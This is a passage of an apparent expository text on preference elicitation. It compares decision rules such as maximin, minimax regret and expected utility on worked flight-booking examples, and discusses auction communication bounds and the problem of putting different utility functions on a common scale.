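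Benabbou and Perny avoid listing them all by working backwards from the last decisions. Suppose a traveller who misses the connection can take a hotel room or a night bus, and every function in U ranks the hotel higher. The system can then drop every policy that includes the bus, because replacing the bus with the hotel improves the policy:

0.8 × u(noon) + 0.2 × u(hotel) > 0.8 × u(noon) + 0.2 × u(bus)

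This step relies on one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the parts two lotteries share don't affect the choice between them. The system therefore never has to ask how the night bus compares with anything else.

Benabbou and Perny point out that the method eliminates nothing in some trees, because every policy in them is potentially optimal. They therefore ask questions during the backward search, so that each answer can remove some partial plans before the system combines them into longer ones.

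### Features that users define for themselves

People often care about something less specific than the catalogue attributes discussed so far, such as whether a car is safe, and they disagree about what that means. In Boutilier's 2009 lecture, one user's definition of safety requires front and side airbags, a good rear crash rating and certain child restraints, while another's requires particular brakes and high-performance tyres.

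Boutilier models this by adding a bonus p to the utility of any car that meets the user's definition:

u(x) = r(x) + p if x is safe by that definition, and r(x) if it is not

Here r(x) is the utility of the car's catalogue attributes. The simplest definitions are lists of requirements, which the system learns about by asking questions such as "Do you consider this to be a safe car?" If the user accepts one car and rejects another that differs only in lacking side airbags, the definition must include side airbags.

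The system may not need to learn the rest of what the user means by "safe". In Boutilier's example, any safe car must have a certain feature, that feature rules out another one, and the user cares more about the second feature than about safety. Suppose a safe car must have side airbags, and the rental firm's convertible has none. The customer values renting the convertible at $500 and the best car with side airbags at $350 before any bonus for safety, and would pay $100 extra for a safe car. The car with side airbags is then worth at most $450, so the convertible is the right choice whatever else the customer means by "safe".

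If safety were worth $200, the car with side airbags could reach $550, and the system would have to ask whether the customer considers it safe. Boutilier notes that refining the definition matters more as the bonus grows. But if the cars were equally good apart from safety, the system could stop once the customer called one of them safe, since no other car could be better.

The argument about the convertible works because the definition refers to catalogue attributes. Boutilier separates features defined this way from judgments like "cute" or "sporty looking", which have no objective definition. A system therefore cannot use a catalogue to rule out every cute car as the best choice.

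### When the relevant information is itself enormous

Eliminating irrelevant questions helps only if there are few relevant ones. In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid on bundles of items, because the value of one item may depend on which others they get. Governments have sold radio spectrum licences this way. With L items there are 2^L − 1 possible bundles, so a bidder would have to give more than a billion numbers to state their values for 30 items completely.

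Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, note that an auctioneer who asks step by step can skip the value of any allocation that earlier messages have ruled out. But they prove that any procedure guaranteed to find the *efficient* allocation, the one with the highest total value, needs at least 2^L − 1 numbers in the worst case, where L is the number of items. That is as many as it takes to describe one bidder's preferences completely.

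A small auction shows why. Two bidders have these values for two items, a and b:

| | a alone | b alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bidder | $3 | $4 | $10 |
| Second bidder | $6 | $7 | $10 |

Every way of dividing the items gives a total of $10. If the first bidder instead valued item a alone at $3.50, the best division would give item a to that bidder and item b to the other, for a total of $10.50. A small increase in any of the six numbers would likewise make one division better than some of the others, so all six are relevant.

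The same construction works for any number of items. For any values v of the first bidder, the second bidder's value for a bundle is what the first bidder would value all the items at, minus what the first bidder would value the items outside that bundle at. Every division of the items then has the same total value. Suppose an auction produced the same sequence of messages for two such pairs of bidders, one whose first bidder has values v and one whose first bidder has values v′. Each bidder's messages depend only on that bidder's own values and the earlier messages, so the auction would produce the same messages and the same division if the pairs swapped partners.

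When the bidder with values v faces the partner of v′, the best division gives the first bidder the bundle S with the highest v(S) − v′(S). When the bidder with values v′ faces the partner of v, it gives the first bidder the bundle with the lowest v(S) − v′(S). One bundle can satisfy both conditions only if the difference is the same for every S. The difference is zero for the empty bundle, which is worth nothing under v or v′, so it is zero for every bundle and v and v′ are identical. The auction must therefore run differently for every possible v, so its messages must carry as much information as v does.

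Nisan and Segal's result assumes that bidders follow the procedure honestly, so the difficulty does not come from lying. The result describes the worst case, and in many real auctions the early bids would rule out most allocations. But for some probability distributions over bidders' values, even the expected amount of communication grows exponentially if the auction is to do better than selling everything as one lot. Nisan and Segal do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

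Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one helps only if the auctioneer knows something about the form of the bidders' values. For two bidders and 30 items, their results give the following:

| What the auctioneer knows about the values | Numbers needed for the best allocation | What less communication can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "more is never worse" | At least 1,073,741,823 | Half the best total, by selling everything as one lot; any higher guarantee takes at least 155 million bits |
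| Each extra item adds no more value as the bundle grows | At least 155,117,519 | Half the best total, with 60 numbers |
| Items are substitutes, so a higher price for one never reduces demand for another | At least 30 | Nearly the best total, with communication that grows only moderately with the number of items |
| Items are identical | At least 30 | Nearly the best total, with communication that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items |

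GAI models can help in the same way. If a bidder's values fit a model with 378 parameters, the bidder can state them all in 378 numbers, and the lower bound of a billion no longer applies.

A system serving one user does not have to reconcile that user's preferences with anyone else's. If the 30 items have known prices, the user can name the best bundle by answering yes or no for each item, but first has to work out which of more than a billion bundles is best.

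## Which option should be chosen when the utility function is only partly known?

Suppose the traveller choosing among flights A, B and C stops answering and asks the system to book one. The traveller's utility function could still be either u1 or u2. No flight dominates another, so none can be eliminated. The system needs a rule for choosing one flight based on the possible values of all three.

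Statisticians and economists devised the best-known rules around 1950 for people who did not know the state of the world, such as a farmer choosing a crop without a weather forecast. In preference elicitation, the utility functions in U take the place of the states. The rules require utilities to be comparable across functions, which they are here because the flights are valued in dollars.

### Four rules and two answers

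*Maximin*, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, picks the option whose lowest possible utility is highest:

max over x of { min over u in U of u(x) }

*Expected utility* assigns a probability p(u) to each possible utility function u and picks the option x with the highest weighted average, Σ p(u) × u(x). The *equal-weights* rule, usually credited to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is the special case where every function has the same probability.

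*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, looks at what the user could lose. The regret of an option under one utility function is how far it falls short of the best option under that function. Its max regret is the largest such shortfall:

MR(x, U) = max over u in U of { max over y of u(y) − u(x) }

The rule is to choose the option with the smallest max regret. Under u1, the best flight is A, worth $400, and flight C falls short of it by $100. Under u2, the best flight is B, worth $650, and C falls short by $50. Flight C's max regret is the larger of the two shortfalls, $100.

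| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value (maximin) | $350 | $200 | $300 | A |
| Average with equal weights | $375 | $425 | $450 | C |
| Average with probability 0.6 on u1 | $380 | $380 | $420 | C |
| Max regret | $300 | $200 | $100 | C |

Leonid Hurwicz published a compromise between pessimism and optimism in 1951, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces its history. His rule gives weight α to an option's lowest value and 1 − α to its highest. Someone still has to choose α, which sets how pessimistic the system is. The system books B if α is below 1/3, C if α is between 1/3 and 0.8, and A if α is higher.

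The rules' choices can differ more than they do for the flights. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) gives an example with four options, whose values in the first and second states are 1 and 9, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 4. Maximin picks the option worth 4 in both states, minimax regret picks the one worth 2 and 7, and weighting the states equally favours the one worth 1 and 9.

Whether flight C is potentially optimal depends on the weighted averages of u1 and u2, but the maximin and minimax regret choices do not. A flight's value under a weighted average lies between its values under u1 and u2, and its regret is never above the larger of its regrets under u1 and u2, so the extremes of U determine both choices.

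### The price of a guarantee

Boutilier used a small table in his 2009 lecture to show how much maximin can give up for a better worst case:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under u1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Under u2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Under u3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Max regret | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Maximin picks D3 because its lowest utility is 2, while the lowest for each other option is 1. D3 is one unit better than D2 under u3 but five units worse under u1 or u2. Maximin would still pick D3 even if D2 were worth 7,000 under u1 and u2, because the rule depends only on each option's lowest value. Minimax regret picks D2, which is always within one unit of the best option.

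There is still a practical case for lower bounds. In *Numeric Estimation of Partial Utility Models for Automated Preference Interviewing*, Aaronson, Stolze and Ströbel (2002) proposed ranking products by their lowest possible utility in online shops, where a customer may leave at any moment and elimination may leave a long list of products. They proposed this partly because an average can become less accurate as answers arrive.

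Suppose a flight is really worth $400 to a user, and the system knows only that its value lies between $200 and $600, so the midpoint of $400 is exactly right. If the user then says the flight is worth more than $350, the midpoint rises to $475, while the lower bound rises from $200 to $350. As long as the answers are correct, a lower bound can only move towards the true value. Customers can also easily understand it as the least the product could be worth to them.

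But more accurate bounds don't always produce a better ranking. Suppose one flight is worth $500 and another $450, and the system has lower bounds of $400 and $300. Using maximin, the system books the better flight. If another answer raises the second bound to $420, it switches to the worse one, even though neither bound has become less accurate.

### An extra flight that the system does not book

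Minimax regret has a different defect, which appears when the list of options changes. Suppose the airline adds flight D, worth $650 under u1 and $0 under u2.

| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Flight D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under u1 | $400 | $200 | $300 | $650 |
| Under u2 | $350 | $650 | $600 | $0 |
| Max regret without D | $300 | $200 | $100 | |
| Max regret with D | $300 | $450 | $350 | $650 |

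The best value under u1 is now $650 instead of $400, so the regret of A, B and C under u1 rises by $250. Flight C's max regret rises from $100 to $350, while flight A's stays at $300, its regret under u2. The system therefore books A instead of C, although it has no new information about the user and doesn't book D.

A system that maximises expected utility would not switch from C to A. It chooses C over A as long as the probability of u1 is below 5/7, and adding flight D does not change that probability. If u1 and u2 are equally likely, switching to A costs the user $75 on average. A travel site could cause the switch deliberately, by listing D in order to sell A, or accidentally, by leaving D on the list after it had sold out.

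The switch has a rationale, because max regret measures the possible loss against the best flight on sale. With D on sale, booking C could leave the user $350 worse off than booking the best flight, while booking A could leave them at most $300 worse off. The problem also disappears if the system can ask one more question, whether the user prefers A to B. If so, it books D, and if not, it books B.

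Adding an option changes the regrets of the others only if the new option is strictly better than all of them under some utility function in U. A dominated option never meets this condition, so a system can safely delete dominated options before calculating regret.

Adding a dominated option can change people's choices. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 106 people could keep $6 or trade it for a Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose an inferior pen, and 46% of them took the Cross pen while 2% took the inferior one. Minimax regret can't explain this shift, because adding the inferior pen doesn't change the regret of either original option.

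Gulko and Leung's rule, *maximin safety*, measures how far each option is above the worst one available under each possible utility function, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. They argue that it is about as reasonable as minimax regret. It seems a poor fit for a booking system, though, because a seller could influence the choice by listing flights that nobody would want.

### What each rule gives up

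Another way to compare decision rules is to list conditions that a sensible rule might meet, and then prove which rules meet them. The mathematician John Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that became a book chapter in 1954. Clemens Puppe and Karl Schlag restate and extend his results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006). Applied to utility functions instead of states, six of the conditions hold for both maximin and minimax regret:

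- The rule ranks all the options, with no circles.
- Relabelling the options or the utility functions makes no difference.
- An option that is better under every function ranks higher.
- The ranking holds up in the limit when utilities change gradually.
- Listing a utility function twice makes no difference.
- If two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is no worse than choosing either.

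The coin toss can reduce the maximum expected regret. If the system books A with probability 1/7 and C with probability 6/7, the expected regret is about $86 under either utility function, compared with a maximum regret of $100 for booking C outright. The lower figure is only an average over the random draw, so a traveller who ends up on flight A and turns out to be in a hurry still has the full regret of that choice.

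Maximin and minimax regret differ on two other conditions. The *independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the ranking of two options not depend on which other options are available. Maximin meets this condition. Minimax regret does not, as flight D shows, and meets only a weaker version that covers added options that are never uniquely best.

The other condition, *independence*, means that the ranking does not change when every option carries the same additional risk. Minimax regret meets this condition and maximin does not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the airline will cancel whichever flight the system books and move the user to a replacement worth $600 under u1 and nothing under u2. The expected values become:

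| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under u1 | $500 | $400 | $450 |
| Under u2 | $175 | $325 | $300 |

Maximin now selects B instead of A, although every flight has the same risk of cancellation and the same replacement. Minimax regret still selects C, because all the regrets have halved.

Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is the only rule that meets the six shared conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a limited form of independence that covers only shared risks worth the same under every function. Minimax regret is the only rule that meets the six shared conditions, full independence, and the weaker condition on added options. No rule can therefore meet all eight conditions, because it would have to be both maximin and minimax regret. The proof requires the possible values under different functions to overlap, as they do for the flights. Without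 any overlap, a rule that ignores some of the functions can meet the same conditions.

Equal weights satisfy both forms of independence but depend on how someone lists the functions. Suppose the traveller with time to spare could be one of three types, who differ only in which meal they prefer, and none of the flights serves meals. The list now has four functions, three of them with the same values as u1. The averages become $387.50 for A and $375 for C, so the system books A because of a preference that has nothing to do with the flights.

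| Rule | Adding an option that the system does not choose | Adding the same risk to every option | Listing a function twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Minimax regret | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Equal weights | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Expected utility | No effect | No effect | No effect if the copies share the original probability |

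Expected utility avoids all three problems, but relabelling the functions can now make a difference, because the system has to weight them by how likely they are. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses the same contrast to define ambiguity by how people behave. If someone's choice between A and C depends on whether D is available, Stoye treats this as a sign that they perceive ambiguity.

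### Should the system use a prior instead?

A Bayesian would have the system form a prior over utilities, because it usually knows something about its users and treating every utility function alike discards that information. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this objection in their 2006 paper and say it is why people often consider minimax regret too cautious. They agree that a prior may be entirely appropriate when the system can find a good one, but give three reasons for using minimax regret in other cases.

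One reason is that priors over utilities are hard to construct for a wide range of users, and hard to compute with. Even a prior over a single number can be difficult to justify. Suppose a traveller values each hour saved at between $20 and $80, and the system has to decide whether to pay $45 more for a flight that is an hour shorter. If every dollar value in that range is equally likely, an hour is worth $50 on average, so the system pays. But the same range can be described as a willingness to spend between 1.25 and 5 hours to save $100. If every number of hours in that range is equally likely, an hour is worth only about $37 on average, so the system does not pay.

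Minimax regret needs only the two bounds. Paying could leave the user at most $25 worse off, and not paying at most $35, so the system pays. But if the upper bound were $60, not paying could leave the user at most $15 worse off, and the system would keep the longer flight. An extreme value that hardly any traveller holds can therefore decide the choice.

A company with records of many earlier customers is in a better position to form a prior. Chajewska and Koller built their prior from interviews with only 51 other patients. Such a company also serves enough people for the average result to matter.

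The second reason is that some clients want a guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues report that this has caused friction in procurement, where companies use automated elicitation to choose among suppliers. Clients do not want to "leave money on the table", even if the chance is small. They want a firm limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions, which an average under a prior does not provide.

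The third reason is that max regret limits the expected loss under every prior on U. For any option x and any utility function u in U, the definition of max regret gives

max over y of u(y) − u(x) ≤ MR(x, U)

Multiplying both sides by p(u) and adding up over all the functions, whose probabilities sum to 1, gives

Σ p(u) × [max over y of u(y) − u(x)] ≤ MR(x, U)

The left-hand side is the expected loss from choosing x instead of the option that is truly best for the user. For flight C, this loss is at most $100. If u1 has probability 0.6, it is 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $50 = $80.

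The bound also limits how much a system can gain by using a prior to choose the flight. If the probability of u1 is 0.8, the best booking is A, worth $390 on average, but C is worth only $30 less. Maximin's gain in guaranteed value is limited in the same way. Flight A guarantees $50 more than the $300 that C guarantees, and this gap can never exceed C's max regret. Under the utility function where C is worth least, A is worth at least its own guarantee, but it can't be worth more than C by more than C's max regret.

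The inequality holds for every option, so it doesn't prove that minimax regret is the right rule. Minimax regret picks the option with the lowest limit. A Bayesian has little reason to object to that choice if the limit is a few dollars, but choosing with a decent prior could do much better if the limit is $300, as it is with flight D on the list. Boutilier and colleagues found that a fairly small number of questions often brought max regret close to zero. When max regret is zero, the chosen option is at least as good as every other under every function in U, so it is acceptable under all the rules.

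### Worst cases over whole utility curves

Researchers in finance and operations research mostly took the maximin route. According to *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Armbruster and Delage argued that fitting a single utility function to a few answers is risky, because other functions nearby may fit just as well. They proposed keeping all the functions that fit the answers, along with general facts such as a dislike of risk, and choosing the option with the highest expected utility in the worst case:

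max over x of { min over u in U of EU(x, u) }

This is maximin applied to lotteries, and the field built on it is called *preference robust optimisation*. The idea goes back to Maccheroni, who worked out which preferences fit such a rule.

Later work, such as that of Haskell and colleagues, allowed for uncertainty about both the person's attitude to risk and the probabilities of the outcomes. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies a related worst-case method to decisions in healthcare operations, where language models supply varying weights on the objectives.

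*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* warns that worst-case decisions may be too conservative when U is large. However, worst-case decisions are not always the most cautious about risk. The paper's method starts with all increasing, concave utility functions that run from 0 at the lowest payoff to 1 at the highest, with a limit on their steepness. A *concave* function, in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, describes someone who does not seek risk. The lowest of these functions is a straight line, so before the system has asked anything, the worst-case rule ranks investments by their average payoff, as if the user didn't mind risk.

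For example, suppose the user can have $4,000 for certain or toss a coin for $10,000 or nothing. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $10,000, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under every function, while the $4,000 could have a utility as low as 0.4, so the rule selects the coin toss. If the user says they would rather have the $4,000, its utility must be above 0.5, and the rule selects the $4,000 instead.

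The same paper offers an alternative for when questioning ends early. The system uses a measure of distance between functions to find the smallest and largest utility functions that still fit the answers, then picks an estimate between them. This estimate may describe a typical user better than the worst case does, but a choice based on it no longer has a worst-case guarantee.

The most recent work also drops the assumption that people maximise expected utility. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, instead use *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. They calculate how much cash a firm must add to a risky investment to make it acceptable to someone, such as a regulator, whose preferences are only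 partly known.

This problem has three unknown functions. One gives the value of gains and losses, and the other two describe how the person weights the probabilities of gains and of losses. The firm has to add the largest amount required under any combination of these functions consistent with the answers. If three possible regulators would demand $2 million, $3 million and $5 million, the firm has to add $5 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that this largest amount is also the smallest one acceptable to every possible regulator.

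The model can represent people who give certainty extra weight, which the standard gamble cannot. But the system must learn three curves instead of one, and the method was tested only on synthetic questions.

### Caution measured in money

In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva also start from a set of possible utility functions, but measure the worst case in money. The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the amount of money for certain that is exactly as good as the lottery. For a lottery p and utility function v, it is

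c(p, v) = v⁻¹(EU(p, v))

where v⁻¹ turns a utility back into an amount of money. The cautious rule values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent under any function in the set.

In their example, a person thinks that a coin toss for $10,000 or nothing could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to them. The cautious value is $3,500, so this person would rather have $4,000 for certain. Worst-case expected utility can give the opposite result. Suppose the two ends of the range come from these functions, again on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $10,000:

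| | Utility of $4,000 | Expected utility of the coin toss | Certainty equivalent of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More averse to risk | 0.55 | 0.5 | $3,500 |
| Less averse to risk | 0.45 | 0.5 | $4,500 |

The certain $4,000 has a different utility under each function, and worst-case expected utility uses the lower one, 0.45. The worst case for the coin toss is 0.5, so the rule picks the coin toss. The certainty equivalent of the $4,000 is $4,000 under both functions, and rescaling either function doesn't change certainty equivalents.

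The cautious rule can fit choices like those Allais described, which no single utility function can fit. In one experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, more than half of 95 people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with only two utility functions. The lowest certainty equivalent of the 80% chance of $4,000 is $2,904, less than the certain $3,000. The lowest certainty equivalent of the 20% chance of $4,000 is $535, more than the $530 for the 25% chance of $3,000.

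The cautious rule rests on a weaker form of independence. If a person prefers a lottery to a certain amount, they must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. A preference for the certain amount may change after such mixing, so certainty can have a special appeal. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a person's ranking of money lotteries fits the cautious rule exactly when it meets this condition, compares every pair of lotteries, has no cycles or sudden jumps, and puts more money above less. Their later paper, *Caution and reference effects* (2024), deals with loss aversion and the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it.

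Another of their results applies when a system can rank two lotteries only if every function in U agrees that one is at least as good as the other. This leaves many pairs unranked. To complete the ranking, the system could follow the principle "when in doubt, go with certainty", and choose a certain amount over a lottery unless every function in U rates the lottery at least as highly. They prove that the only way to complete the ranking on this principle is to use the cautious rule with the same set U.

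The cautious rule can be as pessimistic as maximin. If each flight's dollar value is the amount of money the user would find just as good, the rule books flight A, because A has the highest guaranteed value. If the functions in U all have constant relative risk aversion and differ only in its degree, the rule ranks options exactly as expected utility does under the most risk-averse function. An automated financial adviser using the rule this way would treat a new client as the most risk-averse investor consistent with the client's answers.

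## Can possible utility functions be compared on one scale?

The rules in the last section all compare numbers from u1 with numbers from u2, which made sense because both were in dollars. Choices among lotteries don't supply such a unit. If u describes a user's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, because both rank every option and lottery in the same order. The factor a changes the unit and b moves the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

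This freedom is harmless when there is one known utility function. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses it to *normalise* any utility function to the usual range of 0 to 1, by subtracting the worst outcome's utility from each utility and dividing the result by the gap between the best and the worst. But when there are several possible functions, the booking can depend on how each one was written down.

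### Two rescalings that change the booking

If we divide every number in u2 by ten, the traveller in a hurry still prefers B to C and C to A, and ranks all lotteries over them as before.

| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under u1 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Under u2, divided by ten | 35 | 65 | 60 |
| Max regret | 30 | 200 | 100 |
| Average with probability 0.6 on u1 | 254 | 146 | 204 |

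Minimax regret now selects A instead of C, because A's regret under u2 has shrunk from 300 to 30. Expected utility also switches from C to A. Dividing u2 by 10 ranks the options by expected utility in the same order as keeping the original u2 and cutting its probability from 0.4 to about 0.06. A prior over utilities therefore means little until someone has fixed the units.

Now normalise each function over the three flights instead:

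| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under u1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Under u2 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Maximin's choice changes from A to C. Shifting the zero of u2 is enough to cause this, since subtracting $300 from u2 for every flight makes the lowest values $50 for A, $200 for B and $300 for C. The shift does not affect the choice under minimax regret or expected utility, because the $300 cancels in every comparison between flights. Boutilier and colleagues could therefore assume non-negative utilities in their 2006 paper on minimax regret and add that nothing critical depended on it. A change in the unit of u2 does not cancel, so it can change the choice under either rule.

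### Shared best and worst outcomes

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, asked when it makes sense to average over utility functions. (The doubled "expected" refers to averaging over outcomes and then over functions.) His answer is *extremum equivalence*, which requires all the functions in U to have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and to assign the same utilities to those two outcomes, such as 1 for the best and 0 for the worst.

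The argument turns every option into a gamble between those two outcomes. A user with utility function u finds option x exactly as good as a standard gamble with a chance u(x) of the best outcome. A system that doesn't know u therefore faces a gamble in two stages. One stage draws the user's function, with probability p(u), and the other plays the standard gamble for that function. The overall chance of the best outcome is

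Σ p(u) × u(x)

which is the average utility. Every function in U favours a higher chance of the best outcome over the worst, so the system should pick the option with the highest average.

Suppose all travellers agree that arriving at noon is best and arriving the next morning is worst. If the evening arrival has utility 0.75 for half of them and 0.95 for the rest, booking it for an unknown traveller is as good as an 85% chance of noon and a 15% chance of the next morning. On this scale, maximin picks the option with the highest guaranteed chance of the best outcome, and regret is how much of that chance the user gives up.

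The common range also limits the influence of unlikely functions. In dollars, a function with a probability of 1% that values flight B at $100,000 adds $1,000 to B's average, which would decide the booking. On a scale from 0 to 1, it could add at most 0.01. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies the parallel case of an agent that averages over ethical theories, where one theory can dominate despite low confidence in it. It proposes replacing the ordinary average with a trimmed mean or a median. These reduce the damage from one extreme theory, but they still compare numbers from different theories, so a bad choice of units can distort the result.

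### When users disagree about what is best

The three flights don't meet Boutilier's condition at all, since A is best and B worst under u1, while B is best and A worst under u2. His argument therefore doesn't support normalising over them. Such disagreement is common wherever taste matters. For example, an apartment above a bar in the centre of town may be one tenant's first choice and another's last.

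A system can sometimes restore the condition by including outcomes that aren't for sale. If all travellers prefer lower fares and shorter journeys, a free trip on the fastest route is best for everyone, and the slowest, most expensive trip is worst. This works for attributes such as price, time and safety, where people agree which end of the scale is better, but not for colour or neighbourhood.

Even then, the booking can depend on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose flight B costs $400 more than A and is 10 hours faster, while C costs $240 more than A and is 7 hours faster. If an hour saved is worth $20 under u1 and $70 under u2, this gives exactly the differences between flights used so far. Let fares run from $0 to $1,000 and journeys from 5 to 15 hours. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is then $1,200 under u1 and $1,700 under u2. C is worth $100 less than A under u1 and $250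 more under u2, so with a probability of 0.6 on u1, C's advantage on the normalised scale is

0.4 × 250/1,700 − 0.6 × 100/1,200 ≈ 0.059 − 0.050 = 0.009

and the system books C. If someone extends the list of conceivable journeys to 35 hours, the gaps become $1,600 and $3,100. C's advantage becomes 0.032 − 0.0375, which is negative, so the system books A. All users agree on the best and worst outcomes in both versions, and the 35-hour journey isn't for sale.

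The problem arises because the two-stage gamble assumes that the best outcome is the same prize whichever utility function the user has. A traveller in a hurry may gain more by moving from the worst trip to the best than a traveller with time to spare. Normalising treats these gains as equal, but they can't be equal for both lists of journeys. It also gives the preferences of someone who barely cares which flight they take as much weight as anyone else's, and for someone who doesn't care at all, it would require dividing by zero.

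Extremum equivalence makes the average coherent, but giving each function's range equal weight is a further judgment, and one that is easy to overlook in practice. In his 2002 paper, Boutilier normalised utilities to between 0 and 1 "for convenience". In a footnote, he conceded that averaging over utility functions requires "calibration assumptions", and suggested that a "disquieted reader" treat utility as expected monetary value.

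### Money as the common unit

If utility is measured in money, one unit is one dollar under every utility function. The system then doesn't need to know the user's best and worst outcomes, which can also differ from one function to another, and comparison queries about fares are enough to find the values. This approach suits procurement best, because a buyer who picks the wrong supplier loses actual money.

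Measuring utility in dollars requires utility to be linear in price, so that another $100 matters equally whether the fare is $200 or $900, including when the money is at risk. Lecture slides by Bruda (2023) state that money "does not behave as a utility function", since people usually value a lottery below its average payoff. Suppose an airline offers a bumped passenger either $150 or a coin toss for $400 or nothing, and the passenger's utility is the square root of the money received. A system that measures utility in dollars chooses the coin toss, which averages $200. The passenger would prefer the $150, because √150 is about 12.2 and the toss has an expected utility of only 10. The error is likely to be small when the sums are small compared with the user's wealth, so it should matter less for a hotel room than for a pension.

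Certainty equivalents, which the last section used for the cautious rule, don't require this straight line. They still count a certain dollar as equally important under every function, though, and that is open to question. Dollars are not even the only available unit. Since an hour is worth $20 under u1 and $70 under u2, the system could measure regret in hours:

| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Choice |
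|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max regret in dollars | $300 | $200 | $100 | C |
| Max regret in hours | 4.3 | 10 | 5 | A |

Both rows describe the same two possible travellers. The hurried traveller would pay a lot to save an hour, so their losses look large in dollars and small in hours.

A dollar scale seems right when the job is to spend the user's money as the user would. It is harder to defend when u1 and u2 stand for different customers whose interests should count equally. If an executive would pay $300 to avoid a stopover, and a student who dislikes it just as much would pay only $40, a dollar scale gives the executive's dislike 7.5 times the weight of the student's.

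Comparing possible utility functions on one scale is the old problem of comparing utilities between people, which neither common experience nor biology clearly solves. Narens and Luce (1983) described mechanisms by which two people could agree completely about whose preference is stronger without their utilities being truly comparable. In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) examined the argument that people's utilities must be comparable because all humans belong to one species, and found it uncompelling as it stands. Some outcomes, such as those of the prenatal tests discussed earlier, also have no sensible price.

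### Fixing the scale with questions

A system can also choose two *anchor outcomes*, set their utilities at 1 and 0, and use standard gambles to place everything else on that scale, as Braziunas and Boutilier did for GAI models. The anchors can be any two outcomes that every function in U ranks in the same order, not only the best and worst. But choosing any pair again assumes that the difference between them matters equally under every function. The dollar scale, for example, comes from using two trips that differ only by $100 in fare as anchors, and the hour scale from using two that differ only by an hour.

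Sometimes the user can supply the missing comparison between units of u1 and u2. Suppose u1 describes a traveller who has no job interview that afternoon, and u2 describes the same traveller with one. Before the interview is confirmed, the system can ask, "If there were an even chance of an interview, would you book A or C?" Choosing C gives up 100 units of u1 if there is no interview and gains 250 units of u2 if there is one. A traveller who chooses C must therefore value a unit of u2 at least as much as 0.4 units of u1, which rules out dividing u2 by ten.

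The question makes sense because the traveller could face that choice. If u1 and u2 are instead two guesses about someone's settled tastes, the equivalent question is whether they would rather be a patient person on flight A or an impatient one on flight B. Nobody can make that choice, and it's not clear what anyone would base an answer on.

### Ratios instead of differences

Dividing utilities instead of subtracting them removes the unit. For each utility function, the system can calculate each flight's utility as a share of the best available flight's utility, then pick the flight whose lowest share is highest. The lowest shares are 54% for A, 50% for B and 75% for C, so the system books C. It would still book C if u2 were divided by ten, because the shares would stay the same.

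Moving the zero does change the ratios. Suppose the hurried traveller's figures omit the $1,000 value of getting to the interview, which any of the flights would achieve. Adding it raises A's share under u2 to 1,350/1,650, or 82%, while C's lowest share is still 75%, so the system books A. Ratios therefore need a meaningful zero, as costs have, and they break down when the best available utility is zero or negative.

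A system can cancel both the zero and the unit of a utility function by dividing each regret by the range between the best and worst available flights under that function. The booking then depends on the worst available flight. Suppose flight E is also on sale, worth $200 under u1 and nothing under u2 because it lands after the interview. C beats E under both functions, so no user would want E. But E widens the range under u2 from $300 to $650, which cuts A's largest relative regret from 100% to 46%. C's stays at 50%, so the system switches from C to A. Ordinary regret avoids this problem because a dominated option never affects it.

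### What works without a common scale

Dominance needs no common scale because each comparison stays within one utility function. For any positive a, a × u(x) + b is at least a × u(y) + b exactly when u(x) is at least u(y). For the same reason, rescaling doesn't change which options are potentially optimal or the probability that an option is best. This remains true when mixtures of u1 and u2 are allowed. Flight C was the best choice for weights on u1 between 1/3 and 5/7. Dividing u2 by ten changes that range to between about 0.05 and 0.2, but C is still potentially optimal.

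| | Moving one function's zero | Changing one function's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance and potential optimality | No effect | No effect |
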